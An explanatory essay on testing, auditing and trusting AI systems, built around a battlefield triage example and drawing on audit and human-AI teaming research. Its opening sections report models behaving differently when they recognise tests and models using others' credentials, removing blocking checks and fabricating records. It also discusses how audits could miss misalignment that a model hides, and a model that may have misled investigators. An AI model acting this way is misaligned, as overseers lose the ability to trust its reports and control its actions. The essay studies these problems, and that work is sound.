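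Researchers can help settle this by suppressing the internal signals associated with recognising a test and seeing whether the model behaves differently. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that when Anthropic did this with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to between 1 and 9 percent. If those figures are right, the model's perfect score depended partly on recognising the test. Suppressing the signals may also have disturbed something else, so the model may not misbehave at the higher rate in normal use. Even when researchers find the signals for one kind of awareness, they may miss other things that influence the model's choices.

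### Outside evaluators and legal audits

Developers have an interest in favourable results, and much testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard. Competitors can test each other's public models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. Independent organisations can test more deeply if a developer gives them internal access.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much outside investigators' findings depend on their terms of access. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it, and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. However, they could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had agreed to answer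 seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Much like the medic, they depended on a system's account of events that they had no time to check.

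The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, interview staff, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar behaviour. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a first group of outside assessors who would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These protocols matter because assessors who hope to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism.

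Even with better access, evaluators may not detect a model that hides its faults. Redwood Research argues that current assessments would probably miss a misaligned model that often recognised audits and could hide its misalignment. It proposes measuring how well models can do both before deciding how much weight to give a clean result. To see why this matters, suppose an evaluator initially puts the chance that a system has a serious hidden fault at 10 percent, a figure invented for illustration.

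| Chance that the audit would detect the fault | Chance of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 0% | 10% |

Auditors can estimate how likely they are to detect a fault by practising on models in which other researchers have planted one. Redwood Research mentions a recent exercise in which the audit failed to identify such a model. OpenAI uses AI agents as auditors and gives them a lot of computing power to search for faults. Infobae reports that these agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. These findings show that the audits can detect some faults, but not what share they detect.

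Audits required by law could cover developers that would never volunteer for one. A law could also give auditors the right to choose their own questions and to publish answers the company dislikes, both of which Wijk and colleagues had to negotiate. It could make developers liable for withholding records. But legal powers would not give auditors a better way to detect hidden misalignment, and a company that has to pass a fixed list of tests has a strong incentive to train its models on similar tests.

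An audit of a developer's model would also leave out whatever the army later did to it. If the army tuned the model to an experienced medic's profile and connected it to patients' records and helicopter dispatch, the audited model would be only one part of the software that ranks the casualties. Someone would have to test the whole system on the army's own cases and repeat the tests after every update.

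## Trust in teams of people and AI systems

Tests of the whole triage system should include the medic, because the software's results depend partly on her. She reports injuries the software cannot sense, and it sends her to patients she has not seen. They form a human-AI team, in which people and AI systems depend on each other's work to reach a common goal. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review focused on military work, treats trust as central to teamwork.

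### Why a team might need trust

The argument that teams need trust has three premises:

1. A team does best when each task goes to the member who is best at it.
2. The team loses most of this gain if someone rechecks every result.
3. Acting on a result without rechecking it requires trust.
4. Therefore a team needs trust to gain much from dividing its work.

Suppose 100 casualties need a decision about evacuation. The medic takes 2 minutes to make each decision herself and 1.5 minutes to check one the software made.

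| What the medic does | Her time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Makes all 100 decisions | 200 minutes | None |
| Checks all 100 | 150 minutes | 25% |
| Checks one in five | 30 minutes | 85% |

Checking fewer decisions lets more mistakes through. If the software gets five of the 100 decisions wrong and the medic catches every mistake she looks at, she catches all five by checking everything, but only one on average by checking a random fifth. Checking a fifth saves her two more hours and misses four more mistakes on average. That might be worthwhile when the software is ordering bandages but terrible when it is deciding who gets a helicopter.

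The first premise is a little too simple. Chiou and Lee, cited in the National Academies' review, point out that relying on AI can make sense even when it does a task worse than a person would, because the person can then attend to something more important. The medic may rank casualties better than the software and still be right to let it rank them while she stops a haemorrhage.

### Dividing the work without trust

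A sceptic can reject the third premise. The army could set a rule that the software decides about casualties who can walk, the medic decides about the rest, and a clerk checks one decision in five. A medic who follows this rule relies on the software but may have no opinion of it.

The second premise also fails for results that are quick to check. Finding a hospital with a free operating theatre may take many calls, but one call can confirm the software's answer. If checking took 6 seconds instead of 90, the medic could check all 100 results in ten minutes and save 95 percent of her time, which is more than she saved by sampling.

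Sampling doesn't fully remove the need for trust. If the clerk checks 20 decisions and finds no mistakes, he can rule out only error rates above about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The officer who lets the other 80 go ahead unchecked accepts that risk. Unless she has nobody to check them, she does so because she expects the software to decide well, which is trust. A team can therefore work without every member trusting the software, provided that whoever sets the rules has grounds to trust it.

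The National Academies' review suggests another reply, which is that fixed roles suit narrow tasks better than situations in which goals change. Suppose the road to the hospital closes, and the urgent question becomes who can survive a night in the field. Following the old rule about who can walk may now send the wrong people first. The software may also have information the medic lacks, such as the location of a worse casualty in the next valley. The review warns that people may distrust a system for acting on such information, even when it is performing well. In that case, a short message about the other casualty would help the medic more than the results of last week's sample.

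### Whether an AI system is a teammate or a tool

Some researchers object to calling software a team member. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team*, thinks the word "partner" wrongly treats AI as human. He argues that people have to consider a human partner's feelings, whereas only the answers of an AI system matter. *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a post on a human factors forum, reports another objection, that AI systems lack robust mental models and have little self-awareness. It also gives the usual reply, that search-and-rescue teams include dogs, which lack human cognitive abilities too.

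Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023) argue in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* that participants in this dispute often confuse how people see an AI system with how they work with it. They define "teamness" as the extent to which people and AI produce results that nobody can break down into individual contributions. In 2005, for instance, amateur chess players working with computers beat grandmasters and chess programs, and they could have done so while regarding the computers as mere objects. Conversely, people say "please" to machines that they don't consider teammates.

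The label can still affect trust. In an online experiment with 778 people, presenting a language model as a teammate instead of a tool significantly increased their trust in it. The model was the same, so the label gave them no better reason to trust it. An army that called its triage software a teammate might get medics to check it less without making it safer.

Researchers still debate whether AI should be more like a tool or a teammate, as in the essays collected in *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025). *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes a third option, the "sidekick", which does some of the work itself and helps people do the rest.

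### People as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) suggests that people who work with opaque AI systems should see themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat dogs. A dog can learn complex tasks and do them reliably, but nobody can see how it reaches its decisions, and it may disobey. Its handler learns to sense when it is likely to misbehave and decides when to let it off the leash. Wood thinks this familiarity matters more for trust than technical knowledge does. A dog's owner may trust it more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about why dogs behave as they do.

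Under this approach, the medic would take part in the software's training and try to trick it. For example, she might give it readings from soldiers with cold fingers and discover that it misjudges their pulses. She would decide when it was safe to use in the field, and afterwards she would help technicians investigate its mistakes.

Wood acknowledges several ways in which AI systems differ from dogs:

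| | Dog | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of a fault | One animal | Possibly every machine on a network |
| Causes of mistakes | Fear, frenzy and other emotions | Programming errors, bad or poisoned data, electronic attack |
| What a mistake suggests | Usually a problem with one situation | Often a larger fault in the system |
| Sincerity | A dog can show it | It is unclear how a system could have it |

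Soldiers' attachment to robots is another problem. Armies use robots partly to reduce the risks soldiers take, but one soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Wood suggests pairing each handler with an AI program that technicians can load into replaceable machines. The handler could then lose a machine without losing the program she knows.

Familiarity may be a weaker basis for trust in software than in dogs. A handler sees what her dog does next many times a day, while a medic may never learn whether the software's ranking was right. An update can also change the software overnight, so the medic's feel for the old version may mislead her about the new one. Wood concedes that even with pets, the trust that comes from familiarity does not translate directly into accurate predictions.

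Wood also holds the handler responsible for what the system does, which makes clear who has to stop it when using it would be too dangerous. Holding the medic responsible seems fair when she ignores a weakness she discovered in training, but much less fair when someone has poisoned the training data without her knowledge. In that case, those who built and supplied the software should answer for the fault.

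AI advice may also weaken the sense of responsibility a handler needs. Schelble and colleagues (2026) found that people making ethically hard decisions felt less stressed and less responsible when an AI advised them than when a human did, although they thought the AI performed worse. Less stress might help a medic think clearly, but feeling less responsible might make her slower to overrule the software.

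The experiments on everyday moral dilemmas suggested that distrusting an AI adviser does not protect people from its influence. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports the same pattern among 6,896 people in 12 countries.

Wood focuses on military systems, where there is little evidence to test the proposal. In the same special issue, Shekh and colleagues reviewed research on lethal autonomous weapons and found very little about operational decisions to deploy them. Summerville and colleagues found, as the In the Moment trial had, that people trusted a system more in mass-casualty scenarios when its decisions aligned with their own, but a handler also has to know when that trust would be a mistake.

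### Whether teams beat their best member

A team of people and AI can do better than the people alone but worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes both comparisons, using 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The table gives the differences in standard deviations. A positive number means the team did better.

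| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| With the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| With the better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| With the better of the two, in creative tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| With the better of the two, when people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
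| With the better of the two, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People gain more over working alone when the adviser is better than they are, but they also overrule it when it is right. This helps explain the last two rows. One set of experiments shows the pattern across several tasks that used the same interface. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In classifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

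These results are partly out of date because AI systems have improved so much since 2023. If the pattern still held, human-AI teams would do worse than the AI alone more often as AI systems overtook people at more tasks. But in over 95 percent of the combinations studied, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the losses may reflect that arrangement more than teamwork in general.

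Only three of the 106 experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. On average, these teams beat whichever of the two did better alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but the true difference could be anything from −0.42 to 0.87. This is too little evidence to show whether fixed rules for dividing the work can replace trust.

Later research includes teams in which the machine helps without giving an answer. In the same special issue as Schelble and colleagues, Smith and Schnell describe a system that monitored fighter pilots' eyes, head position and workload and directed their attention with intuitive cues. With this help, the pilots performed better, trusted the system more and had a lighter workload. The study does not show that the team beats its best member, because nobody tested the machine flying alone.

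### A quiz tournament with AI teammates

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found an advantage to teaming people with AI agents, even though the agents were better than the people. In the study's tournament, 23 experienced quiz players formed nine teams and competed in 24 matches. Before each round, every team chose two of 16 AI agents, knowing them only by nicknames such as "Magicarp".

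In one part of each match, the players agreed on an answer, saw what their two AI teammates suggested, and then gave a final answer.

| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| The players before seeing any suggestions | 42.8% |
| One of the team's AI agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI agent on every question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| The whole team | 81.7% |

The teams beat a standard that depended on knowing in advance which AI agent would be right, which nobody could know. They also improved with practice. When the two agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1 percent of the time early on and 75 percent later.

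Part of the advantage came from the design. The question writers wanted people and AI agents to make up for each other's weaknesses, whereas a medic and her software may get the same cases wrong. The agents also ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind today's best. Newer models might know more of what the players contributed.

The teams rarely misjudged advice overall. They gave up their own correct answer for a wrong suggestion 1.7 percent of the time, and failed to adopt a correct suggestion 3.9 percent of the time. But when one AI agent agreed with the players' wrong answer, they missed the correct suggestion 64.5 percent of the time. A second opinion can therefore make matters worse, because if one program supports the medic's mistaken ranking, she may pay less attention to another program's correct ranking.

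The other part of the match tested delegation. A moderator read a question, and any player or AI agent could interrupt to answer it. A team could lose points for a wrong answer and could not try again. Teams could mute an AI agent for the rest of the game, but had to decide before knowing how it would answer.

Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on. Together, the teams achieved 79 percent of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But they muted an agent at the best moment only 9 percent of the time. They acted too late in 73 percent of cases, often after wrong answers had already lost them points, and too early in the other 18 percent, by an average of almost ten questions in a twenty-question game.

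Muted agents still made suggestions in the other part of the match. A team could therefore distrust an agent's judgment about when to answer and still use its knowledge. Similarly, the medic could read the software's estimates of blood loss without letting it dispatch stretcher teams.

### Early mistakes

In one quiz tournament, an AI agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether its team would mute it. One agent interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka", with 90 percent confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and its teammates immediately asked to mute it for the rest of the game.

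A few early answers are weak evidence of how reliable an AI agent is. Suppose a team drops any agent that makes a mistake in its first three answers. The team has a 27 percent chance of dropping an agent that is right 90 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³) and a 34 percent chance of keeping one that is right only 70 percent of the time (0.7³). Judging each agent on more answers would help the team tell them apart, but in triage wrong answers could kill patients, so medics should use exercises to learn about the software's mistakes.

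Sometimes a single mistake deserves a strong reaction. The agent was very sure of its wrong Willy Wonka answer, which casts doubt on its other confident answers. One error in software can also reveal a fault in every copy. If a medic discovers that her tablet misreads cold fingers, every medic with the same version has reason to trust it less on patients with cold fingers.

The National Academies' review describes studies in which people split into a high-trust group and a low-trust group when using highly reliable automation that sometimes failed. Their general readiness to trust did not explain the split well. The review suggests measuring distrust separately from trust, because distrust may be more than a low level of trust.

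### Repairing trust

Researchers distinguish violations of competence, which involve inability or error, from violations of integrity, which involve dishonesty or moral failure (*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026)). Triage software that misjudges a pulse commits a violation of competence. If it reports checking a patient's allergies when it has not, the medic will probably see a violation of integrity, whether or not software can lie.

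Much of the evidence on repairing trust comes from experiments with robots. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), an apology that accepts blame can restore more trust than a denial, and a denial can be worse than saying nothing. Promises are risky because breaking one reduces trust more than failing after a simpler attempt at repair.

Accepting blame does not always seem to be the best way to repair trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and then explained why. Blaming outside factors repaired trust best, while admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least. The two findings can both be true, since one compares apologies with denials and the other compares explanations. Neither shows that the robot deserved the trust it regained, and a designer who chose whichever message restored the most trust could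 end up with a robot that blames outside factors for its own failures.

Attempts to repair trust with words also lose their effect with repetition. Esterwood and Robert found that after three violations, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes this as a "three strikes" limit. But the violations came one after another, and *When Robots Say No* points out that trust may not have had time to recover between them.

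*From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026) reports that simple apologies and explanations can be enough to repair trust after minor violations, while severe ones require substantial compensation and commitments with clear deadlines. Triage software cannot compensate a dead soldier's family or commit to a date for fixing a fault, so repairing trust after a death is mostly the job of the army and the developer, who can do both.

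Changed behaviour seems to repair trust better than words. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* cites research in which showing people that a system had improved raised their trust above its original level. This fits a 2021 analysis by Hancock and colleagues of 69 studies with 7,769 participants, in which a robot's performance was the strongest predictor of trust. Unlike an apology, an improvement can also make the system more trustworthy. Still, an improvement could lead a medic to trust the system too much, because a better pulse sensor doesn't improve the software's estimates of burns.

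An explanation is most useful if it shows the medic which results to doubt, such as pulses taken from cold fingers. After a false report about allergies, it is harder for her to know what else to doubt, because the software may have falsified other reports, including its account of what went wrong. Until someone else has examined its records, she has good reason to check everything it does, even if the software then saves her only a quarter of her time.
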